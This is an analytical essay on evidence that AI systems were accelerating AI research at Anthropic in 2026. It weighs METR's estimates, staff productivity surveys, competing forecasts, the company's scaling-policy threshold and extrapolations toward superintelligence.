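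This explains many of the curves, but the jumps still matter. An account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless, so the sudden change is real for a user who needs the whole answer, even though a researcher with a finer measure could have predicted it.

Later work found that scoring was only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, which measures how badly they predict text. On some tasks, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even under a metric that gives partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that some of these thresholds can be forecast. They trained small models specifically on a task and used the results to estimate when larger models could do it without that training. In the best cases, the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing,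 a small range given that training runs have grown by many orders of magnitude.

An index such as AECI has the opposite weakness. Because it averages over hundreds of tests, it can rise smoothly past the point where a model becomes reliable enough to work alone for a day. METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

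A faster pace of research is evidence for a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the other possible causes. A hiring spree, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It considered this figure very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

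The 80% applies to the end of the period. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic had said something similar about Mythos Preview. In a passage from Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, based on interviews with the people who made the advances. It admitted that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public.

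If AI supplied 80% of the extra pace, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The formula for total amplification, 1/(1 − g), then gives a loop gain, g, of about 0.4. METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 give gains of about 0.2 and 0.6. This range runs roughly from Ramez Naam's calculated gain to the highest estimate by Tom Cunningham and his co-authors, and all of it is below the threshold of 1. However, the formula applies only if the pace has settled. If the loop is still strengthening, the pace might keep rising past double.

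Employees report far larger effects. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

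In a 2025 trial run by METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may not have become better at judging the effect. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, reported a median self-reported gain of 2x among heavy users, with a mean above 3x. One reader in a LessWrong discussion posted by wunan didn't believe these figures and cited the METR trial.

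Survey answers also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI had made them a median of three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value when AI makes it easy to write programs that nobody needs. Looking back, respondents estimated the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

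Counting output avoids some of these problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa used this figure in several economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. In every model, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' productivity. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions. The result depends most on the one about code quality, and AI may write longer programs for the same job.

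Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the gain more strictly. AI gives a fourfold speed-up of labour if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its present AI tools and having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, without AI. The post considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were doing that in spring 2026, and said that evidence to the contrary would sharply shorten its forecasts.

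### Who was too low and who was too high

Most forecasts for 2026 underestimated the speed of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. METR's comparable result, after removing other causes, is 1.7, so his forecast was probably too low. It could still be right, because if the true acceleration was 1.3, at the bottom of METR's range, AI's share would be about 1.24, which is within his range.

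METR's staff were also surprised. They had reasoned that AI progress depends on ever more computing power and that ideas get harder to find, so a clear acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, made predictions on 14 January 2026 for the year ahead. A month later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative".

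Anthropic came closer in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. But Anthropic had the data, and most of the year in question had passed by then. It was describing the present, which is easier than forecasting.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, forecast the acceleration well. In it, a fictional company's AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and by January 2027 its successive models have doubled and then tripled the pace. Mowshowitz thinks reality is several months ahead of the scenario. However, the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms, while METR's ratio covers overall progress, which also depends on computing. If algorithms supplied between half and two thirds of past progress, an overall speed-up of 1.7 from AI means that algorithms improved 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast,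 which is on schedule or a little ahead for October 2026.

Anthropic made the most aggressive public forecast of how capable the models would be. In March 2025 it told the American government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or surpass Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explained at length why its author was sceptical. In November 2026 the forecast period had a few months left, but by McCandlish's account, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A system as capable as the one Anthropic described surely could.

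The sceptics therefore look more accurate so far about the level of ability than about its rate of improvement. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other, as the population forecasters were when the total population was ahead of the doomsday curve but its growth rate had already begun to fall.

### A threshold that takes months to notice

Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration in advance, in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the definition's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing or other inputs. By the time both conditions are met, Anthropic plans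 to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

The feedback loop does not change in kind when progress becomes twice as fast. By the amplification formula, a settled doubling corresponds to a loop gain of 0.5, half the level at which runaway begins. The company's threshold is still useful for testing whether people notice a crossing when it happens.

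In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the staff survey behind it was small and crudely worded, and that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do all of the research. Model 2 finished training in July. In August, Anthropic published another risk report and said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR later compared this report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

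At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted report, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the investor statement concerns the direction of the company's research.

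Because the policy uses the word "expect", the company can act on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. This is sensible for a change that shows up late in the data, but it also makes the date of the crossing a matter of judgement. Another reason to doubt Cotra's reading is that the policy compares present progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compared it with the average since March 2024. Progress at 1.9 times that average may be a smaller multiple of the fastest sustained rate in the same period.

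Some of the delay was unavoidable. If progress speeds up from 13.6 to 26 points a year, scores rise above the old trend by only about one point a month. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.7, one point above the trend, as within the normal range of error. After six months the gap would be about six points, the same as the gap Mythos Preview opened in one step. Someone who saw every score immediately would therefore need more than half a year to distinguish a doubled pace from one unusually good model.

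The rest of the delay came from secrecy. The evidence that settled the question came from internal models, so outsiders could not see the bend in August. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on how fast progress was inside the company and where the company stood against its own policy.

### From twice as fast to superintelligence

Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years because, in the words of her subtitle, "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She starts by working out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled.

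Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, they must improve about 2.5 times as fast to double the total rate while training compute grows at its past rate. If they supplied half, they must improve about 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

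Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. She assumes that the two matter about equally, so that with no extra computing for experiments, research speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. To make algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast, labour must then be 4 to 9 times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes ever more labour. She estimates that after several months at that pace, labour would need to be about ten times as productive, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day. She calls this estimate very uncertain and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

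She notes that the result matches the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls surprisingly well, but METR trusted those polls so little that the match adds almost no support. The squaring step is a more serious weakness, because it rests on an assumption about how easily researchers' labour can substitute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 3.5 to 7.4.

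If labour could replace experiments less easily, with an elasticity of 0.5, more labour could at most double research effort. The calculation would then have no solution, because algorithms could not improve 2.5 times as fast unless computing for experiments had also grown faster than before. METR's result is therefore some evidence against the tightest version of the computing bottleneck, but it is not decisive, because the growth METR confidently ruled out was in computing for training, not for experiments.

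The step from there to superintelligence depends on what the pace does next. Suppose that progress in October 2026 was twice as fast as a year earlier:

| What happens to the pace | Pace in October 2027, compared with the old rate | Progress during that year, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | 2 | 2 |
| It takes another year to double again | 4 | 2.9 |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | infinite | unlimited |

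Only the last row gives anything like superintelligence within a year by itself. It is the halving series from the arguments of the 1990s, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so all the doublings after a one-year doubling fit into the following year. Progress in the middle row is still very rapid, with almost nine years of progress in the two years to October 2028.

METR's fit doesn't show which row is right, because its second piece is a straight line and extending it gives the first row. The case for compounding has to come from the argument about labour, in which better models speed up researchers, who then produce better models sooner. Whether this effect outpaces the growing difficulty of research depends on the returns parameter, and estimates of it fall on both sides of 1. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress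 within the next 12 months. It added that it was not confident in this result and that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, is slower. It extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads, and projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. That would start a feedback loop without people, while Cotra's subtitle puts superintelligence at about the same time or earlier.

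The projections in the table diverge soon enough to test. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, Anthropic's pace should reach four times the old rate by about April 2027. Its scores would then be rising by about 4.5 points a month, compared with 2.3 at a constant pace. A few months of internal results should be enough to tell the difference, but the public would know only if the company released them.

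The best evidence against compounding comes from tests of whether AI can do research unaided. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues ran "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. Another run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had much the same result.

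Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic's internal models that autumn were more capable. Authors may also judge an approach too harshly when it differs from their own. But AECI contains mostly questions with checkable answers, while these tasks required deciding what was worth trying and whether the result meant anything. Agents that handle the engineering but fail at those decisions are roughly what one would expect from METR's interviews, in which people led and AI assisted.

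The result is harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain in labour. If a researcher spends more than a tenth of the time on judgement that AI can't speed up, the whole job can't go ten times as fast, however quickly the agents write code. Either Anthropic's researchers had reduced that part of their work to less than a tenth, or AI was speeding up their judgement as well, or the true gain was smaller than Cotra's estimate. Shadow evaluations of the newer internal models would help to separate these possibilities if they covered several dozen papers and included some human work, without telling the judges which was which.
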